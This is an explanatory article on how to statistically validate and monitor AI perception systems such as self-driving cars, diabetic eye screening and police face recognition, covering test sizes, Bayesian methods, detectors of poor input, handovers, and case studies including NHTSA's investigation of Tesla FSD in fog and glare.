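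Proving a claim that is close to the measured value takes a large trial. If the true sensitivity were 87.4%, a trial would need about 1,300 people with the disease to have an 80% chance of showing that it exceeded 85%. To include that many, it would have to enroll 5,400 participants at the original trial's prevalence, or 26,000 in a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease. The MASAI trial needed more than 100,000 women because its main outcome affected fewer than two in 1,000.

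Results for smaller groups are much less certain. IDx-DR identified all 16 people with the most advanced disease, but by the zero-failure rule its sensitivity for such patients could be as low as 83%. Analysing noisy images separately makes the groups smaller still. If 20 of the 198 people had blurred photographs and the system identified 17 of them, the interval for its sensitivity on blurred photographs would be 64% to 95%.

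### Pai's 26,393 images

Pai calculated the size of a test set for the runway-sign network from the gap between its highest acceptable miss rate, 12.4% of images, and the specified 10%. Half the gap, 0.012, is the tolerance ε, the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true miss rates. The chance δ of a larger difference must be no more than one in 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its true value, then gives

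n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

or 26,393 images, which Pai specifies must be independent and representative.

The number is high because the inequality holds for any miss rate, including 50%, where chance variation is greatest. For a miss rate near 10%, the usual bell-curve approximation gives about 6,800 images.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, because 26,393 independent images could require 26,393 separate approaches to a sign. The developer could instead verify the limit that matters for safety, one missed sign in 5,000, with 15,000 complete approaches and no missed sign. A system that failed as rarely as Pai's formula predicts would pass this test 47% of the time. If the test allowed one missed sign, it would require 23,700 approaches, and the system's chance of passing would rise to 67%.

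### Adding earlier evidence

Engineers know something about a system before its final test, and Bayesian methods let them use that knowledge. They start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revise it as results arrive. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, warn that standard priors can be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare. For example, with the Jeffreys prior, a common default for people who claim no prior knowledge, showing that the failure rate is below p takes about 1.9/p failure-free trials instead of 3/p. The prior reduces the required testing by more than a third, with no evidence about the system to justify the reduction.

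Zhao and colleagues recommend conservative Bayesian inference instead. The engineer makes only a limited claim, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is at most a tenth of the limit. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits the claim. In this case, the 80% sits at exactly a tenth of the limit, and the other 20% sits just above the limit, where an unsafe system is hardest to detect. If θ is the initial confidence, the number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence is about

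n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (0.9p).

The table applies this to the US death rate, for which the zero-failure rule requires 272 million miles.

| Initial confidence | Trials needed | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7/p | 519 million |
| 50% | 3.3/p | 297 million |
| 80% | 1.7/p | 157 million |
| 90% | 0.8/p | 75 million |

Earlier evidence therefore greatly reduces the testing needed only if it is strong, and the engineer has to justify treating it as strong. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing this evidence from the development process and formal verification. But a proof that tiny pixel changes do not alter a network's answer is weak evidence for 90% confidence about a self-driving car's rate of fatal crashes in fog.

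Critics of Bayesian methods object that two engineers can reach different conclusions from the same test if they start with different priors. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) accept that choosing a single prior is often controversial, so they calculate results for a set of priors and report the range. They apply this method to language models, but it would also suit a pedestrian detector. A regulator could require the whole range to lie below the limit.

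Both approaches still require independent trials. Zhao and colleagues report that some researchers believe dependence between trials has a negligible effect when failures are rare, but add that this needs more study. That belief is hard to accept for successive video frames.

### Does a software update reset the count?

Strictly, test miles are evidence only for the version of the software that drove them. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a mailing-list post, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes an unchanged system and an unchanged pattern of use. Retraining a network can alter millions of its parameters, and so change its answer to any image. If a company released new software every three months and drove 50 million miles with each version, a version with no deaths would support only a rate below six deaths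 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the US average.

Discarding all the miles driven by earlier versions would be too pessimistic, because successive versions usually share most of their design and training data. Zhao and colleagues mention an extension of their method that allows the failure rate to change between versions. To use it, the engineer must state how closely the old and new rates are related, which is hard to justify for a retrained network.

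Replaying old recordings is more direct. The new version's failure rate cannot exceed the old version's failure rate plus the rate of new failures, which are cases where the new version fails and the old one succeeded. If a company replays three million recorded encounters and finds no new failures, the rate of new failures is below one in a million. Staff need to examine only the recordings on which the two versions disagree.

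Replay works best for networks that interpret images. It cannot show how a pedestrian would have reacted if the car had moved differently, and recordings from an old camera don't contain the noise that a new one would produce. Developers also have to set aside some recordings that they use only for the final check.

### Monitoring after release

A system's failure rate can change even if its software stays the same, for example when a lens gets scratched, a hospital buys a new scanner, or the winter sun is low. Staff can watch for such changes by tracking image brightness or the share of scans that the network flags. A shift in either measure gives early warning, but it does not show how many errors the network makes.

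Counting errors directly is slow. Suppose a network reads 50 scans a day and one in 100 shows cancer. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the hospital would need about 70 cancers, or nearly five months of scans, to have a good chance of noticing. It would also have to wait for someone to discover the cancers the network missed.

Those missing answers, or labels, distort the record. Patients the network flags have further tests, so the hospital soon learns which alarms were false. Patients it clears go home, and a missed cancer may not appear for years. The hospital can have doctors re-read a random sample of cleared scans, but if one in 1,000 contains a cancer, they will read about 1,000 scans for each one they find. It can also add scans with known cancers to the daily work, much as volunteers walk past the cameras at the start of a deployment under the Home Office's policy.

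For vehicles, the human benchmark is incomplete because drivers do not report every crash. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated true figure of 382. Robotaxi companies have to report even minor incidents, so comparing raw counts would make their vehicles look worse than they are. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles and judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

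The institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because it publishes its driverless mileage and other companies are not required to disclose theirs. Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, but it was 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping a separate running estimate for each situation, such as rain at night. The data can come from normal service or from shadow mode, in which the network runs without controlling the vehicle. If the system assigns an 80% probability to being in fog, it adds 0.8 of a success or failure to the fog count and the rest to other situations. The method then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs.

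They tested the idea on a network that finds people in driving images:

| Situation | People in the images | Found | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rainy night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

The overall figure does not show how the network performs in fog. Herd and colleagues treat fog mainly as a condition that needs more data. But if the 22 people are independent cases, the 95% interval runs from 10% to 43%, which is already enough to show that the network performs worse in fog. The evidence would be weaker if several of the people were in the same picture, as they may have been.

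The separate estimates depend on sorting the data correctly. If the system wrongly filed 1% of the clear-day cases under fog, about 42 easy cases would join the 22 hard ones, and the estimate for fog would rise from 25% to about 50%. Herd and colleagues also used images that people had already labelled, but in service a missed pedestrian in fog goes unrecorded unless another sensor or a person notices the miss.

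## Choosing what the system does when its input is poor

A running estimate of how often a network fails in fog is useful only if the system behaves differently in fog. Designers have five main options, which they often combine. The last is the minimal-risk manoeuvre, which an automated vehicle performs by itself when it cannot continue safely.

| Response | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
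| Carry on cautiously, for example at a lower speed | A good estimate of how far the sensors can still see | The estimate is too high |
| Abstain | Someone else who can decide in time | A queue builds up, or the patient never reaches the specialist |
| Hand over to a person | An attentive person and enough warning | The person is distracted, slow or too trusting |
| Use a second kind of sensor | A sensor that the same noise does not affect, and a rule for disagreements | Noise affects both sensors, or the system believes the wrong one |
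| Make a minimal-risk manoeuvre | Enough working sensors to find a safe place to stop | The car stops where it blocks an ambulance or where other drivers hit it |

Carrying on cautiously sounds the simplest, but a car that slows down in fog has to know how far ahead it can detect a pedestrian. If that distance is D, the car takes t seconds to react and its brakes slow it at a rate a, the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

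v = a(√(t² + 2D/a) − t).

On a wet road, a car that takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 4 m/s² can stop in time from 58 km/h if it detects a pedestrian 40 metres away, but only from 39 km/h if the detection distance is 20 metres. If the car drives at 58 km/h on the assumption that it can detect pedestrians at 40 metres, but fog has cut that distance to 20, it will hit the pedestrian at about 46 km/h.

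### How many cases to decline

A system that abstains on its hardest cases makes fewer errors, but somebody has to deal with the cases it declines. Suppose a network reads 1,000 scans. It gets 8 of the 800 sharp ones wrong, 12 of the 150 slightly blurred ones and 20 of the 50 badly blurred ones. A doctor who read the blurred scans would get 9 of the slightly blurred ones and 10 of the badly blurred ones wrong.

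| Scans declined | Network's errors | Network's error rate | Doctor's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4.0% | 0 | 40 |
| 50 badly blurred | 20 | 2.1% | 10 | 30 |
| All 200 blurred | 8 | 1.0% | 19 | 27 |

Declining all the blurred scans instead of only the worst ones halves the network's error rate. But it prevents just three errors, and the doctor has to read 150 more scans. A manufacturer can reach a very low error rate by declining enough cases, so a buyer should ask what share of cases the system declines and what happens to those cases.

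The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule in 1970, which is to decline a case when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from declining. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a referral, the system should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%. Like the threshold for recalling patients, this rule depends on accurate probabilities. The driving model that Mammen and colleagues found to be overconfident in glare would decline far too few questions.

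### Detecting poor input

Some detectors of poor input examine the picture itself, such as its sharpness or how many pixels are completely white. Others measure the network's response, such as its confidence or whether several networks give different outputs. A third kind measures the surrounding conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose a monitor for a self-parking car that combines readings of fog, rain and light with evidence from the network's tests. While the car is driving, the monitor calculates how likely the network is to behave correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

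Every method of detecting poor input produces its own false positives and false negatives. Suppose glare is dangerous in 1% of driving minutes, and a detector catches 90% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. In 10,000 minutes it gives 90 correct alerts and 198 false ones. A driver who gets a false alert about every 50 minutes will soon ignore the alerts. The developer could raise the detector's threshold to reduce false alerts, but then it would miss more of the dangerous glare.

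The glare that a detector misses limits how much it can help. In the earlier example with cells for clear weather, rain and glare, the network failed on about one image in 3,300, mostly in glare. If a detector caught 90% of the glare and the car always responded safely, the failure rate would fall to about one in 12,600, compared with one in 6,500 if it caught 60%.

These figures assume that the detector is equally likely to miss glare whether or not the network fails. This is optimistic when both use the same camera. For example, smooth grey fog can hide a lorry completely, so that the network misses it, and the detector can give no warning because the image resembles an empty road under a dull sky.

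### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

The best-documented dispute about such a detector concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes the car. According to NHTSA, Tesla classes FSD as a Level 2 system, which means the driver must supervise it constantly and with full attention. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also gave its cars a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver.

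NHTSA opened the investigation *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one crash a Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

When the agency closed this first stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

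The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report of that crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. The update would probably not have changed the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

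The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting in some periods. The count also can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody has published how many miles FSD drives in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather.

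In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and listed six more recent incidents to examine. The agency must complete this step before it can seek a recall, according to Reuters (*US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, KSL). It still describes the problem as an alleged defect.

### What the regulator asked for in July 2026

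NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) sent Tesla 24 numbered requests on 2 July. Several would help anyone who has to assess a detector of poor input:

- Counts of the detector's true and false positives and negatives, with the threshold it uses and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data.
- The greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.
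- The time from when an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages.
- Changes made since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused more missed detections.

The agency also asked why Tesla's 2024 update made the "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing it from red to yellow and removing the chime. Tesla may have had a good reason, since drivers learn to ignore an alert that is often wrong, but a driver looking at the scenery may not notice a silent yellow message.

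Another request concerns 15 public statements about FSD. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by claiming that it "can operate in all conditions". The agency wants to know whether such statements are accurate and whether they imply more automation than the cars have. A driver who believes them has less reason to take over when fog or glare hides the road.

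Tesla had to reply by 12 August or face penalties of up to $27,874 a day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, but not for the detector's error counts. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way.

Tesla has started to release version 15 of FSD, which it describes as 25 times better at handling safety-critical cases. The investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown points out in *Tesla (Quick Take)* that Tesla has given no baseline for this figure. Even a real 25-fold improvement on average could leave performance in fog almost unchanged, because most driving is in clear weather.

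### The case for cameras alone

Musk's main argument for using only cameras is that different kinds of sensor can give conflicting readings, and a car that can't determine which is correct is less safe than a car with one good sensor. Tesla had some evidence for this. In 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then the head of its AI work, showed examples in which the radar lost track of a car that was braking hard, or could not distinguish a bridge from a stopped vehicle. The cameras handled the same situations more smoothly.

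Adding a second sensor can make a car less safe if the rule for combining the two is badly chosen. Suppose a camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 100, independently. A car that brakes only when both sensors detect a pedestrian will fail to brake for about 1.1% of pedestrians, 11 times as many as with the camera alone. If it brakes when either sensor detects one, it will miss only one in 100,000, but it will also brake for every false alarm from either sensor. The car can also treat a disagreement between the sensors as a sign of poor input and slow down.

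Radar waves pass through fog and dust that stop visible light, so a radar can still measure the distance and speed of a vehicle that the camera has lost. Radar also has weaknesses, such as false echoes from reflections, according to Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*. Waymo's cars use 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars, according to Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*. In driving benchmarks, combining a camera with LiDAR helped in simulated fog on one collection of recordings and hurt on another.

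Musk may object to poor radar more than to radar in general. According to an Electrek report relayed by 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), he accepted in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. The report adds that such radars are now common.

Tesla also argues that it has improved the cameras, and in April 2025 it announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the loss of performance in glare. A camera normally converts the sensor's raw readings into a picture, which can discard detail in very bright and very dark areas. A network that works from the raw readings could recover some of that detail, unless the sun has already pushed the sensor to its maximum. The method helps much less with dust or fog, which block the light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has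 asked Tesla for the test results.

Tesla gave the agency a document titled "Radar Saves Us", and in its July request the agency asked for everything related to it. The document's contents are not public. As Playtech points out, the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case, so it does not show that Tesla knew removing radar was a mistake. Test data on the same drives with and without radar would be much better evidence, and the agency has asked for the tests behind the document.

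### How long a handover takes

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping that lets the driver look away from the road, gives a useful scale for judging alerts. After asking the driver to take over, the system must keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, unless the vehicle has a severe fault. The rule does not apply to FSD, whose drivers are supposed to be watching already, but an alert immediately before a crash gives them far less than ten seconds.

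Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take back control, but not for all. In a simulator study published in 2017, Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers to take over in non-urgent situations. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest took more than 20. A driver can also have both hands on the wheel well before understanding the situation.

The system still has to drive safely while it waits for the driver to respond. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If it enters fog with 60 metres of visibility at that speed, it will travel six times the visible distance before the driver has to respond. The manufacturer therefore has to design the system to detect fog before the car reaches it, or to brake during the handover.

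Supervising a car that nearly always drives well is also difficult, because people stop paying attention, and even an accurate detector of poor visibility doesn't help a driver who is asleep. Digital Trends describes a Tesla that drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but nobody has yet confirmed from the car's data that FSD was on. NBC News found dozens of videos of people apparently sleeping in moving Teslas, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Tesla with the concern that a new feature seemed to suggest FSD to drowsy drivers.

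### When stopping is dangerous

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo said the cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But some cars sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go, and these came in faster than the staff could answer. Cars sat in the road with their hazard lights on and added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service.

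The cameras were working normally, so noise did not cause these stops. But city-wide fog could have the same effect, because many cars would need help at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help every ten hours. Two people can just about handle that. If fog makes each car need one minute of help every ten minutes, the company needs at least 100 people. A company that plans for the average number of requests will have too few staff in the worst conditions, leaving hundreds of cars stopped.

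Stopping in a fast lane can be fatal. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, reports that a Model 3 was stationary on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, with its driver assistance engaged, before a fatal collision from behind. A similar crash had killed someone in Florida a few weeks earlier. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars stopped because of poor input, a fault or something the drivers did. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also found redactions in federal records of other fatal crashes.

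Fog makes a stationary car especially dangerous because the drivers behind cannot see it. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is usually safer, but the car needs working sensors to get there, and the manoeuvre can itself cause harm. In 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over. A manufacturer should therefore compare the estimated harm from stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder and driving on slowly. It should also count needless stops as failures in its test plan.

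### Unreadable images in Thai clinics

Google's experience in Thailand shows that abstaining can go wrong even in a hospital, where it should be easier than in a car because there is more time. In 2020 Beede and colleagues described how 11 clinics used the company's network to screen for diabetic eye damage, as IDx-DR does. In the first six months, the network rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade.

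Many clinics had no room that could be properly darkened, so the photographs were dimmer and blurrier than those Google had used to develop the system. The protocol referred patients with rejected images to a specialist, which could mean travelling and missing a day of work. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought they could read themselves, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

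The share of patients with at least one rejected image was probably higher than 21%. If each patient had one photograph of each eye and rejections were independent, it would be 38%. But a dark room or a patient's cataracts would tend to spoil both photographs, so the share would be between 21% and 38%.

Rejecting unreadable images also makes the network's measured sensitivity higher than that of the whole screening programme. Suppose the network finds 90% of cases in readable images, 20% of patients have unreadable ones, and half of those patients go to the specialist, who finds every case. The programme then finds 82% of cases. It would find a smaller share if unreadable images were more common among people with the disease. They may well be, because diabetes also makes cataracts more likely, and cataracts can make images unreadable.

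The researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists would look at the rejected images together with the patient's records before anyone asked the patient to travel. In a later study at nine Thai clinics, published in 2022, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had retina specialists review the images after the network did. The network found 91% of sight-threatening cases, and the specialists found 85%. The clinics still referred 32% of the 7,651 patients, including those with unreadable images or poor eyesight.

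In the IDx-DR trial, operators instead tried to fix the image while the patient was still there. The software flagged photographs that were too poor, and the operator could retake them or use drops to widen the pupils. About a quarter of the participants needed drops. The readers could grade the expert photographs of 852 people, and the software gave a result for 819 of them (96%). Fixing the image on the spot is a better response to blur than a referral, but it takes staff time and does not help if the cause is a cataract.

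### How well people catch false face matches

Police forces present human checking as the main protection against wrong matches. The Home Office says that a trained operator compares each face returned by the national database with the probe image, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator confirms. It gives no figures for how many wrong matches they catch.

In 2015 White and colleagues showed people a photograph and a list of candidates that software had picked from a large passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists of adults. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, were 20 percentage points more accurate. The test used passport photographs, which are far clearer than a frame from a shop's camera. The task is hard partly because the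 software picks out close lookalikes, as it did in the Detroit arrests.

Observations on the street suggest the same. Fussey and Murray, of the University of Essex, watched six of the Metropolitan Police's early live trials and reported in 2019 on 42 alerts. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They checked the identity of the other 22, and 14 were the wrong person. If all 16 dismissed alerts were also wrong, officers caught 16 of 30 false matches, or 53%. The numbers are small and the software has improved greatly since. But in the force's latest annual figures, officers left alone only four of the ten people whom the system wrongly flagged, so there is no sign that they have become much better at spotting errors.

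A second check helps much less if the investigator relies on the operator's opinion. Suppose each of them, working alone, would reject 60% of wrong candidates. If they judge independently, 16% of wrong candidates get through both checks, but if the investigator accepts the operator's opinion, 40% do. Of the roughly 4,000 database searches a year that might return only wrong people, 640 would still point to an innocent person if the checks were independent, and 1,600 if the investigator deferred to the operator.

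Software can influence people in the same way. Howard and colleagues found in 2020 that volunteers who were told a computer's verdict on a pair of faces shifted their own judgements towards it. Independent judgements work better. In 2018 Phillips and colleagues gave difficult pairs of faces to forensic examiners, students and software. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance of rating a matching pair as more similar than a non-matching one. The median was 0.93 for examiners and 0.68 for students, and the best software scored 0.96. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best software's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings.

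A police force could use this result by having the examiner rate each candidate without seeing the software's score or ranking. It could also test its checkers by adding, without telling them, searches for people known to be absent from the database and counting how often they confirm a match. This test is inexpensive, and without it a force cannot include human checking in its estimate of wrongful stops.

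### Refusing poor probe images

A police force can also refuse to search with a poor image. New York's police department, for instance, tells its specialists to check whether an image is suitable and to ask detectives for a better one if it is not. Refusing protects innocent people more reliably than asking officers to be careful with the results, because there can be no false match without a search. However, some crimes will go unsolved because the only image is blurred.

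Such a rule is weak because suitability is a matter of opinion, and a detective who wants a lead has a reason to accept a poor image. In 2019 Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law described a case in which New York police had only a heavily pixelated picture of a man stealing beer, and a search with it produced no useful match. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the police searched with a photograph of Harrelson, which was sharp enough to pass a test of image quality, and arrested one of the people the search returned.

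A workable policy would set a measurable minimum for image quality, such as the number of pixels between the eyes, and require the probe image to show the actual suspect. It would also have to cover editing, because software that sharpens a blurred face adds plausible detail that the camera never recorded. The edited image can then pass the quality check and match someone who resembles the invented face. To set the minimum, a police force can test the system on deliberately blurred and compressed photographs and find the quality below which wrong matches exceed the rate it has decided to tolerate.
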